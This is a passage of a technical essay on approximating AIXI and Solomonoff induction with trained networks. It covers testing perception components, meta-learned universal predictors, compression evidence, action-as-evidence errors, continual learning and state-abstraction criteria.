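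The most mathematical part of the case concerns the limits of learning. Sublime defines a quantity $L$ that is positive if a trained network handles problems beyond its examples, zero if it handles only the examples, and negative if it fails even on those. He assumes that $L$ never falls as the number of examples grows, and that it tends to zero as that number goes to infinity. A quantity that never falls and tends to zero can never be positive, so these assumptions imply that no network generalises, yet Sublime agrees that many do. His informal claim that extra data eventually brings smaller and smaller gains to a fixed architecture is more reasonable. That limits how far one network can improve, but a network could still be a useful part of an agent.

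Deep learning's need for data is a harder objection to answer. Özkural put the typical requirement at 10,000 examples or more, whereas Solomonoff's predictor can learn a simple pattern from very few. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep learning models as large curves fitted to large datasets and says that they struggle to adapt to novelty. A general agent will regularly meet things for which it has no dataset. Training on many different tasks may reduce the problem, but a builder has to check whether it has done so for their own agent.

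### Checking a perception component

The published scores cannot show whether a particular network is good enough for a particular agent, but a builder can learn more from four checks.

1. Measure accuracy on the agent's own inputs. People took the ImageNet photographs, and they usually pointed the camera at something. A robot's camera spends much of its time on floors, table legs and blurred walls. The inputs also change as the agent learns, because a better policy takes it to new places, so the builder has to repeat the measurement. Results for each category matter more than the average, as the letter openers show. Rare but costly errors need large samples: if a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test pictures, its true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

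2. Check that the probabilities mean what they claim. A network is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% turn out as it predicted. To test this, sort $n$ predictions into groups of similar confidence, with $n_b$ predictions in group $b$, and compute
$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\big|,$$
which is zero for a perfectly calibrated network. An agent that plans by expected reward depends on this. Suppose that eating an edible mushroom is worth 1 and eating a poisonous one costs 100. Eating pays only if the mushroom is edible with a probability above 100/101, or about 0.99. If the network reports 0.999 but is right only 95% of the time, the agent will eat, and will lose about 4 points per mushroom on average.

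3. Try inputs that the network has never seen. Leave some categories out of training, then show them to the network and see whether its confidence drops. Do the same with familiar objects in bad light, at odd angles or partly hidden. If other people can influence what the agent sees, add pictures that somebody has designed to fool it. An agent that can tell when a picture is strange may be able to look again or choose a safer action.

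4. Find out whether the output still contains what the task needs. A label such as "maze" is correct and useless to an agent that has to get through one. One test is to train a small second network to work out the relevant facts, such as the position of an exit or the number of blocks in a stack, from the component's output alone. If it fails, and a network with access to the original picture succeeds, the component has probably discarded those facts or stored them in a form that the rest of the agent will find hard to use.

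## Training a network to replace the universal predictor

A network that serves as an agent's whole predictor has to do what AIXI's sum over programs does, including the Bayesian updating. It learns to do this, without being explicitly programmed to, when it is trained on log loss with sequences from many different sources.

### Why log loss leads to the Bayesian mixture

Suppose half the training sequences come from coin A, which lands heads 90% of the time, and half from coin B, which lands heads 20% of the time. The network is given the flips in a sequence, but not which coin produced them, and outputs a probability that the next flip is heads. Of 1,000 training sequences, about 550 begin with heads (450 from A and 100 from B). About 425 of those have heads on the second flip too (405 from A and 20 from B). Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency in the data,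 so the best prediction after one head is 425/550, or 0.77.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. Each coin starts with a weight of 0.5. After one head, the weights are 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B, and the predicted probability of another head is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 0.77. The results agree because counting the sequences that begin with heads already multiplies each coin's share of the data by its probability of producing heads.

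The same holds for any number of sources. Let $w_\nu$ be the share of training sequences that come from source $\nu$. The training data as a whole then follow the Bayesian mixture $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$, with those shares as the prior weights. For any predictor $\rho$, the expected log loss over a sequence is

$$\text{loss}(\rho)=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ measures how unpredictable the data are, and no predictor can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is zero if $\rho$ gives the same probabilities as $\xi$ and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by reducing the divergence from the mixture.

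*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Pedro Ortega and colleagues, who published it in 2019. The result concerns meta-learning, which means training one network on many tasks so that it adapts to a new task from its context. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts through changes in its internal activity as it reads the sequence. In an early test on coin flips, researchers matched a network's internal states to running counts of heads and tails, which are all that an exact Bayesian predictor needs to store.

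The network matches the mixture exactly only if it can represent $\xi$, training finds the right weights, and the data reflect the true frequencies. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) call the first two assumptions unrealistic and admit that the conclusion is a tautology once we grant them.

The condition on the data is also harder to meet than the coin example suggests. There are about a trillion possible sequences of 40 flips, so nearly every long context is new to the network, which has to predict from what it learned on other contexts instead of copying an observed frequency. How well it does this depends on its design, which the proof does not cover. The proof also gives no guarantee for sequences that none of the training sources could produce.

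### Training on random programs

A perfectly trained network reproduces whatever mixture generated its training data. To learn Solomonoff's mixture, it needs sequences produced by random programs. These are easy to generate by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording the output. This procedure samples strings from the Solomonoff prior, even though the prior probability of a given string cannot be computed.

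A program may be arbitrarily long, run forever or print forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited program length, the number of steps and output length. They proved that the resulting prior converges to Solomonoff's as all three limits grow.

Their universal machine runs BrainPhoque, a tiny programming language they adapted. Its seven instructions move a pointer along a memory tape, raise or lower the value under the pointer, jump to another part of the program, or print that value. Each program could run for at most 1,000 steps, use at most 200 memory cells and print at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The machine skips unmatched brackets, so every string of instructions is a valid program.

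Most random programs do nothing interesting. Choosing instructions from a distribution that favours useful combinations, instead of uniformly, raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. The Solomonoff prior is defined using fair coin flips, but Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that a non-uniform distribution does no harm in the limit if it is computable, gives every finite string of instructions some probability, and gives ever longer strings a probability that shrinks to zero. The resulting prior is exactly the Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine. A builder can therefore favour training data that resemble the environment the agent will face and still have a universal target. As with any choice of universal machine, the choice of distribution can matter a great deal when data are scarce.

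They trained five kinds of network. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, and an LSTM is a recurrent network with a more durable memory. Two further kinds added an external memory to a recurrent network, in the form of a stack or a tape. The fifth, the Transformer, is the design behind today's language models and looks back over all the symbols in a window of fixed length. Each came in three sizes:

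| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks and LSTMs: layers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Recurrent networks and LSTMs: units per layer | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| Transformers: layers | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Transformers: numbers per symbol | 16 | 64 | 256 |

Each network trained on 64 million sequences, over 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each. All of them are tiny compared with a modern language model.

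### How close the networks came

The best test of the theory uses a source whose exact mixture can be calculated. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated binary sequences from random context trees, which are the hypotheses used in context tree weighting. Context tree weighting is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor for these sequences, so no predictor can do better on average. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, the large Transformer and the large LSTM matched it. In effect, the two networks learned from examples alone the predictor that Veness and colleagues had programmed into MC-AIXI-CTW.

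Earlier work found a similar match on coins that change their bias at unknown moments. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, the trained networks had a total loss over 256 flips within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's.

The evidence for the universal case is weaker. No exact answer exists for sequences from random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, calculated from a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound without access to the program, but the researchers describe it as loose. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

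The study also tested whether training on random programs helps on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Transformers trained only on random programs gained a little accuracy on these tasks, and LSTMs benefited most on the context-tree sequences. The baseline was a predictor that guesses uniformly, so the gains are evidence of some transfer but don't show that the networks had become universal.

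The clearest failure came when Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The Transformers failed, probably because they attach a code to each position and had not been trained on the codes for positions after 256. The LSTMs held up better, and context tree weighting works equally well at any length. Solomonoff's bound is valuable because it limits the total error over an endless sequence, and a predictor that breaks down at four times its training length has no such guarantee.

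The network is also limited in how many steps it can compute. A program in the training set could run for 1,000 steps, but the large Transformer has only six layers, and simulating the program step by step would take about one layer per step. Grau-Moya and colleagues point to two ways around this. Transformers can learn shortcuts for some computations. For simple finite-state machines, the number of layers these shortcuts need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A language model can also write out its intermediate results and read them back, which lets it carry out more steps.

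### From random programs to the internet

Random programs rarely produce anything that resembles human affairs. The distribution includes programs that play chess, but random sampling will practically never produce one. Text from the internet is closer to human affairs because people wrote it about problems they care about, and it includes code, mathematics and arguments with a great deal of structure.

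*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* therefore presents ordinary pretraining as a practical version of the same method. On this view, a language model that minimises log loss on varied text learns a Bayesian mixture over the processes that produce such text. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues call this distribution highly biased but approximately universal, and think this argument may be the strongest justification for how companies pretrain language models. They concede that human data do not cover the outputs of all computable programs, and that even very large Transformers are not universal computers.

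Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for internet text, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from compression. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless compressor that uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a symbol that the predictor gave probability $p$. The total log loss in bits is therefore about the size of the compressed file. A model that has learned to find regularities in general should also compress kinds of data it never trained on.

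Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, to compress image patches and speech, although it had been trained only on text. Chinchilla shrank the image data to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and the audio data to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

These percentages leave out the size of the model itself. At two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up one gigabyte. Solomonoff's prior penalises a hypothesis for its full length, so the weights should be counted, and counting them makes the large model a far worse compressor than ordinary ones.

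In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for a size at which a network could beat standard compressors even when its weights count towards the compressed size. They trained small Transformers on 165-gigabyte sets of raw bytes from text, images, audio and combinations of them. Networks with up to 20 million weights could beat both general-purpose and specialised compressors on one gigabyte of new data, with the weights included, but only for the kinds of data in the training set. A network trained on text and images did well on new text and images but poorly on audio, and the researchers describe transfer to unseen kinds of data as generally weak.

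Networks seem to begin transferring to new kinds of data somewhere between 20 million and several billion weights, but nobody knows where or why. The two studies also used different training data, so size may not be the only cause. A builder with a small network should assume that each of the agent's sensors needs its own training data.

Log loss does not favour weights with short descriptions, which is another way ordinary training departs from Solomonoff's prior. An objective could add the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to describe the data. Shaw and colleagues developed objectives of this kind for Transformers in a 2026 paper and showed that a network at the minimum would compress about as well as theory allows. Standard optimisers do not reach that minimum, so the obstacle here is the proof's second assumption, that training finds the right weights.

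There is also direct evidence that language models deviate from Bayesian prediction. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's predictions should stay the same on average as it extends the data with its own samples. Falck and colleagues tested this on leading language models of the time and found systematic violations. The theory describes only a perfectly trained network, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that the gap between these models and the mixture is large enough to measure.

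### What a small training gap can hide

How much harm does the gap do? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, take a first step towards a general answer. Let $\eta$ be the training gap in bits, meaning the amount by which the network's expected log loss over a whole sequence exceeds the lowest possible value. In the equation above, this is the divergence $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$. Let $S$ be the network's total expected squared prediction error in one environment, whose prior weight in the training mixture is $w$. Li and Teng prove that

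$$S\;\le\;\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The constant in front is about 1.1. The first term inside the brackets is the familiar cost of learning which environment one is in, and the exact mixture pays it too. The second term is the price of imperfect training, and it rises steeply as environments become rarer. For a training gap of only 0.01 bits:

| Prior weight $w$ | $\log_2(1/w)$ | $\eta/w$ |
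|---|---|---|
| $2^{-1}$ | 1 | 0.02 |
| $2^{-10}$ | 10 | 10 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 20 | 10,486 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 30 | 10.7 million |

Li and Teng also prove that the second term is optimal up to a constant factor. For example, take an environment that always prints the same sequence, whose opening symbols have a probability of $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. Change a perfect predictor so that, after this opening, it gives 50:50 predictions for the next 10,485 symbols of that sequence. The opening appears in about one in a million training sequences, and each changed prediction then adds at most one bit of log loss, so the expected log loss rises by at most $10{,}485/2^{20}$, or 0.01 bits. In the environment itself, the opening always occurs, and each 50:50 prediction adds 0.5 to the squared error, for a total of more than 5,200.

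If we average the extra squared error over environments, weighting each by its share of the training mixture, the result is at most $\eta\ln 2$, or 0.007 in this example. The rare environment's error is in the thousands, but its weight is about one in a million, so it hardly affects the average. A network can therefore have an excellent average score and still be useless in a particular environment, and this failure will not be visible in the training loss.

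Assuming a gap of only 0.01 bits over a whole sequence is also optimistic. If a network loses 0.001 bits per symbol over 1,000 symbols, $\eta$ is already 1. That loss is consistent with a network that only guesses, for the whole sequence, in an environment of weight 1/1,000.

Training data offer a partial remedy. Li and Teng show that if the builder devotes a fraction $\lambda$ of the training sequences to the family of environments that matters, the extra error on that family, averaged over its members, is of the order of $\log_2(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the two terms are 3.3 and 0.1. The builder has to reach the same small gap on the new mixture and must know the family in advance, which a universal agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

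The result also suggests that the choice of universal machine matters more than it might seem. If two machines need up to $c$ bits to translate each other's programs, a network trained on one machine's prior and tested on the other's can have an extra error of the order of $c+4^c\eta$. When $c$ is only 10, the factor $4^c$ is about a million.

A network trained on limited data may give zero probability to something that is possible but never occurred in training, which makes its expected log loss infinite. Squared error avoids this problem. Li and Teng find that the part of the average squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, at a rate that depends on the mixture and the sequence length.

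They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, and say they checked and revised them. Even without the longer proofs, the damaged predictor shows that a low average loss does not prevent failures in rare environments.

### The objection that language models only compress statistics

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the whole comparison with Solomonoff induction. They argue that log loss rewards a network for matching the conditional probabilities in its data and does not favour hypotheses with short programs. More computation improves the match but does not change the target. For example, a summary of the observed values 2, 4, 6, 8 makes no prediction about what follows, whereas a short program for even numbers predicts 10 and 12.

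In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim that training approximates the Solomonoff prior, because we can interpret lowering the loss as shortening a program. Zenil and colleagues criticize this claim and say that a later version of the work explicitly assumes a prior already close to Solomonoff's. If so, the argument assumes much of what it was meant to establish.

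The first experiment of Zenil and colleagues used 11,250 simple generators of binary sequences. For each of 48 target sequences, every method saw 16 bits and predicted the next 64:

| Method | Bits predicted correctly | Generators identified |
|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer trained on the 16 bits | 54.4% | 0% |
| Context tree weighting | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Average over matching generators, weighted by program length | 65.4% | 10.4% |
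| Average over matching generators, equal weights | 74.8% | 16.7% |

Context tree weighting had a much lower log loss than the Transformer when predicting the next bit, but it was no better at continuing the sequence. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a model can compress data well without finding the mechanism behind it.

That conclusion is sound, but the experiment provides little evidence about meta-learning. The Transformer had no training data beyond the 16 bits it was given, so it could not learn a prior over generators. The successful methods received a list of candidates that contained the right answer. Weighting the candidates equally also worked better than weighting them by program length, so the benefit came from having the right candidates, not from preferring short ones.

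The second experiment is more relevant because it tests real language models. Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of publicly available models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared these models with a small predictor built in the style of the universal predictor, a mixture of 177,591 programs that gives longer programs less weight. In their code, "Print 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits, and a rule that computes each digit from the previous two takes 20.43 bits.

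They then added the Krichevsky–Trofimov code to the mixture with a weight of 0.10. This code is the counting rule that context tree weighting uses at its leaves, and it predicts each digit from how often that digit has occurred so far. The mixture gives any sequence at least 0.10 times the probability that the counting rule gives it, so the mixture's total log loss can exceed the counting rule's by at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits.

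None of the language models stayed within this limit. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best model trailed the counting rule by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128. When the test continued to 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models and kept growing for others.

The best reply starts with the figure of 3.32 bits, which follows entirely from giving the counting rule a weight of 0.10. A mixture that gave the rule a weight of 1/1,000 could trail it by 10 bits and still be just as Bayesian. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that the three best models behave like such a mixture, and the 7 to 13 bits by which those models trailed would correspond to weights between 1/128 and 1/8,192. Bare strings built from only three digits are also rare on the internet, and the test measures each model on its worst sequence. Li and Teng's theorem allows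 a network that is close to optimal on average to fail severely under these conditions. The test also ignored the probability a model gave to anything except the three digits, which for one model was as much as 83%.

This reply does not apply to the models that kept falling further behind the counting rule. That rule is about as simple as a prediction rule can be, and any mixture that includes it eventually stops falling further behind it, so calling those models "approximately universal" is too generous.

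Grau-Moya and colleagues and Zenil and colleagues disagree less about the theory than their papers' titles suggest. Log loss alone does not favour short programs, but Grau-Moya and colleagues never relied on it for that, because the preference came from their training data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may learn real algorithms internally. The two groups still disagree about whether internet text supplies anything like the right prior, and no experiment has settled the question. Zenil and colleagues would rather search for explicit programs and test them. They name Fable and Astra as systems that already do some of this, and no longer count them as purely statistical language models.

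### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

So far the predictor has only observed, but an agent also acts. A network trained on records of other people's actions can fail badly when it starts to produce its own, a problem Ortega and colleagues analysed in 2021.

In a simple example, a prize is hidden behind one of two doors, equally often the left and the right. The training records come from experts who know where the prize is and always open that door. A well-trained network therefore learns to predict "left" half the time, and it also learns that whenever the player opens the left door, the prize is there.

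Now let the network play, without knowing where the prize is. It samples an action from its own predictions and happens to get "left". This action becomes part of the history, and the network continues to predict as it did in training. In every training record that contains "left", the prize was on the left, so it now gives that a probability of 1. The choice was random and carried no information, and the true probability is still one half:

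$$P(\text{prize left}\mid\text{expert went left})=1,\qquad P(\text{prize left}\mid\text{agent set its action to left})=\tfrac12.$$

The second quantity describes an intervention, in which the agent sets its action from outside the process that generated the records. An agent should update the weights of its hypotheses only on percepts, not on its own actions.

AIXI follows this rule automatically because its programs take actions as inputs and predict only percepts, so an action can't raise or lower a program's weight. MC-AIXI-CTW also follows it by adding action bits to the context without predicting them.

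The network needs training data in which the actions come from a player who has no more information than the agent, and the simplest source is the agent's own experience. Just dropping action prediction from the training is not enough, because the network still learns its other predictions from records in which the player always chose correctly. Adding some records from uninformed players helps only a little. If 10% of the records come from people who choose at random, the prize is behind the chosen door in 95% of all records, and the network will assign that outcome a probability of 95% when it should assign 50%.

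The error also removes the agent's incentive to explore. Suppose the agent could pay a small fee to look through the keyhole after choosing a door but before opening it. Looking could be well worth the fee given the true probability of one half, but an agent that wrongly puts the probability at 1 sees no value in looking.

In an experiment by Zenil and colleagues, a predictor that learned from its own output failed in a related way. Each run started with eight bits of a hidden sequence and added one bit in each of 14 rounds. When the added bits came from the program's current hypothesis, accuracy on the true continuation ended at 53.8%, about where it began. Accuracy reached 99.0% when the bits came from random positions in the true sequence, and 100% when the program requested the bits on which its leading hypotheses disagreed most. In all three cases the hypothesis agreed perfectly with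 the evidence the program had accepted, so that agreement could not reveal the failure.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers) and self-play as practical attempts to correct the mismatch. It also describes Ortega's newer proposal for a universal mixture over whole interaction records, in which the agent's own actions never change the weights. Ortega proved that the total divergence between this agent's actions and the intended ones is finite, but nobody has tested the design in practice yet.

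Models can also act badly when the experts they learn from have no hidden information. In LMAct, a set of six interactive tasks, leading language models of the time could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but still played it badly, and up to a million tokens of expert play often did not help. Both players in tic-tac-toe see the whole board, so the experts had no hidden information that could have misled the models.

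### Learning after the weights are frozen

A Bayesian mixture never stops learning, because every percept permanently changes its weights, whereas a network with frozen weights can learn only from what is in its context. Once an observation leaves a Transformer's context window, it no longer affects the predictions unless the window still contains something the network wrote about it.

Even a large context window is short compared with an agent's life. If each percept takes 1,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds 1,000 cycles, which is less than 17 minutes at one cycle per second. Hutter's imagined agent with a camera lives for about four billion cycles. A recurrent network has no window, but it has to fit everything it has learned since training into a memory of fixed size.

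No context, however long, can teach the predictor a task that had zero weight in the training mixture, because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights and zero stays zero. For any task with positive weight, some sequence of observations will make the mixture settle on it. Genewein and co-workers also identified a subtler case, in which the target is a blend of two tasks from the training mixture. For most mixtures, no context can keep the predictor at the blend, since more evidence pushes it towards one task or the other.

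The alternative is to keep changing the weights during the agent's life. This removes the limit of the window and can add hypotheses that the original training lacked. But it also changes the prior for everything else, and a network that trains only on recent experience tends to forget older skills. A common remedy is to mix old training data with the new. Li and Teng quantify the trade-off. If 10% of the updated training comes from the new task, the two terms in the error bound are about 3.3 and $10\eta$ for the new task, and about 0.15 and $1.1\eta$ for the old ones. A larger share for the new task lowers its terms but raises those for the old tasks. These figures again assume that training reaches a gap of $\eta$ on the combined data.

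Changing the weights may also be a worse way to learn a single fact than putting it in the context. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models often generalise more broadly from information in their context than from the same information learned through further training. This suggests that an agent should keep recent and specific knowledge in its context, and use its weights for knowledge it will need for a long time.

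Li and Teng suggest combining a pretrained predictor with continual learning, and using description length to decide how much new observations should change the predictor. They leave this for future work, along with how to keep a predictor reliable on sequences longer than those it trained on. An agent built today has a limited context window, so its performance depends heavily on which parts of its history it keeps there.

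## Choosing what the agent keeps from its observations

AIXI conditions every prediction on its whole history, so it never has to choose what to keep. An agent with limited memory needs a map $\phi$ that turns each history $h$ into a smaller state $s=\phi(h)$. When two histories map to the same state, the agent treats them alike from then on, so choosing a map means choosing which histories to merge.

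Merging histories into shared states saves memory and also lets the agent learn from repeated visits to the same state. Hutter (2014) notes in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that no history ever repeats. An agent that gave every history its own state would therefore visit each state at most once and could never count what usually follows it.

The agent can merge more of its observations when the state has less to preserve. Preserving every prediction about the future is safe but requires a large state. The state can be far smaller if it only has to preserve the value of each action, but it then supports fewer uses.

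### Enough to predict every percept

Under the strictest condition, two histories may share a state only if they give the same probabilities for the next percept $e'$, whatever action $a$ the agent takes:

$$P(e'\mid h,a)=P(e'\mid \tilde h,a)\quad\text{whenever }\phi(h)=\phi(\tilde h).$$

The agent must also be able to compute its new state using only the old state, the action and the new percept. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a state an "ideal agent state" and proves that an agent can base its actions on it alone without losing expected reward.

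In the tiger problem, one of the tests of MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent can summarize everything it has heard in one number, the count of sounds from the left minus the count from the right. Listening is right 85% of the time, so each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same amount. A difference of two means odds of 32 to 1, whether the agent has listened twice or forty times. Ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 histories but only 11 values of this difference.

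This condition is hard to meet when the agent observes through a camera. The state has to keep everything that helps to predict any pixel, including how clouds move outside a window, even if the agent's reward never depends on the weather.

### Enough to predict rewards and the next state

A state can leave out the clouds if it only has to predict the reward and its own successor. The probability of the next state $s'$ and reward $r'$ must then be the same for all histories that share a state:

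$$P(s',r'\mid h,a)=p(s',r'\mid \phi(h),a).$$

The reduced process is then a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a lamp shows which of two doors gives a reward, and the clouds affect neither the lamp nor the doors. A state that records only the lamp meets the condition. Stochastic bisimulation is a closely related condition that requires only the expected reward to match, whereas Hutter requires the whole distribution of rewards to match.

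This condition guarantees that the small process has the same optimal values and actions as the original at every history. The proof uses a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that a reward $k$ cycles ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the optimal values in the small process and in the original. Both give the same expected reward for the next cycle, so any gap must come from later cycles, where it is at most $\delta$ and counts $\gamma$ times as much. Hence $\delta\le\gamma\delta$, and since $\gamma<1$, $\delta$ must be 0.

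A trained network will meet the condition only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues developed the theory of approximate information states for this case. Such a state predicts rewards and its own successor with bounded error. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives a version without probabilities. It requires every cost and next state that is possible given the full memory to lie within $\epsilon$ of one that is possible given only the state, and vice versa.

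The simplest case shows how such errors build up. If the state predicts its successor perfectly but misjudges each expected reward by up to $\epsilon$, the value of a fixed policy is off by at most

$$\epsilon+\gamma\epsilon+\gamma^2\epsilon+\dots=\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100, and an error of 0.01 per cycle can add up to 1. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the performance loss is also bounded in the worst-case version. It does not show which networks and training methods would find such states in realistic problems.

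### Enough to preserve the value of each action

Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and acts optimally afterwards. The weakest condition with a useful guarantee allows a map to merge histories whenever these values agree to within $\varepsilon$ for every action:

$$|Q^*(h,a)-Q^*(\tilde h,a)|\le\varepsilon.$$

Hutter gives an example with four observations in which the actions make no difference. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, two have value 2/3 and two have value 4/3. One of the 2/3 observations gives no reward and always leads to an observation with value 4/3, so its value is $0+\tfrac12\times\tfrac43=\tfrac23$. The other gives a reward of 1/6 and leads equally often to an observation with value 2/3 and one with value 4/3, so its value is $\tfrac16+\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac23$. If the agent merges observations of equal value,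 the two remaining states still have the correct values, but the agent can no longer predict its next state properly.

The agent can plan with such states as if they formed a Markov decision process, by averaging the transitions over all the histories in each state. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the resulting policy is optimal however the average weights the histories. Otherwise the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so to guarantee a loss of at most 1 point out of 100, the values of merged histories must agree to within 0.00005.

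The number of states needed does not depend on the size of the observations. Hutter proves that for any environment and any tolerated loss $\varepsilon'$, at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{\text{number of actions}}$$

states are enough. For two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a loss of 1 out of a possible 10, this comes to 9 million, whether the camera has 16 pixels or 16 million. To build the map, however, one would need $Q^*$, and an agent that knew $Q^*$ could already read off the best action. The theorem is useful only if a learner can search a rich class of maps and find a good one without knowing $Q^*$ in advance.

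The agent can start by merging states according to their current estimated values instead of their true values. *An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) does this for planning in a process that the agent can compute or simulate. Its algorithm groups states whose estimated values lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, updates the estimates and groups again.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to the model instead of the state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same average of $r+\gamma v(s')$ for every policy in a chosen set and every value function $v$ in another. MuZero, a DeepMind planner, trains its model on a similar principle. Suppose a door leads equally often to a room worth 1 and a room worth 0. A model in which the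 door always leads to a room worth 0.5 gives the same average. If the room worth 0 later becomes worth 0.5, the true average rises to 0.75, but the agent can't update that room's value because the model doesn't contain the room.

Preserving only which action is best is not enough, at least for an agent that learns from its merged states. Hutter shows this with two situations, one poor and one rich, and an agent that cares only about the next reward. Action α pays 1/6 in the poor situation and 1 in the rich one, then always leads to the poor one. Action β pays 0 and 1/2, then leads to either situation with equal probability. Action α is better in both, so a map could merge them without losing the best action. But an agent that always takes α is nearly always in the poor situation and averages 1/6, while one that always takes β averages 1/4. With the situations merged, β wrongly looks better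 because half of its observed rewards come from the rich situation.

### Choosing a map by code length

None of these conditions tells an agent how to find a good map from experience alone. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed scoring each candidate map by how briefly it lets the agent encode its past:

$$\text{Cost}(\phi)=\text{CL}(\text{states}\mid\text{actions})+\text{CL}(\text{rewards}\mid\text{states, actions})+\text{CL}(\phi).$$

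CL is the code length in bits. The first two terms include about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for each probability that the model estimates from $n$ data points. The rewards take more bits to encode if the map has too few states, and the states take more bits if it has too many. None of the terms counts bits for the raw observations, so the agent never has to model them.

Hutter illustrates the score with observations that are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, where the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. The candidate maps keep the last 0, 1, 2 or more observations. His formulas give these costs for 1,000 cycles:

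| Observations kept | States | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

The score correctly selects the map that keeps two observations, and after about 25 cycles the formulas already rank that map above one that keeps nothing. To search larger classes of maps, Hutter suggests splitting or merging states at random, keeping every change that improves the score and occasionally one that worsens it. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) applied the framework, using context trees as maps and an extended version of the score.

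In the second row of the table, one observation halves the uncertainty about the reward, yet the map that keeps it scores worse than the map that keeps nothing, because encoding the states takes as many bits as it saves on the rewards. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) builds a counterexample from this problem. In its environment, the observation changes in 10% of cycles, and a reward of 1 can arrive only at a change, with probability 0.1. A map that records whether the observation has just changed needs 0.517 bits per cycle, while a map that merges everything needs 0.08. The map that contains no information therefore scores better, and this will tend to happen wherever rewards are rare.

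Hutter himself left open whether code length was the right criterion, and he proposed a second version that sums over the possible state sequences so that only the rewards have to be encoded. Yang-Zhao and colleagues leave out the code length of the states. This removes the bias but creates a different risk, because a feature then counts only if it helps predict the reward that immediately follows. Suppose a sign at a fork shows which branch leads to a reward three cycles later. The feature "the sign three cycles ago pointed left" helps predict that reward, but "the sign now points left" does not. The agent could therefore keep the first feature and lose the second, which it needs at the fork. A feature such as "the last sign pointed left" would serve both purposes, but the agent can keep it only if someone has put it on the list of candidates.

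### An agent with logical features

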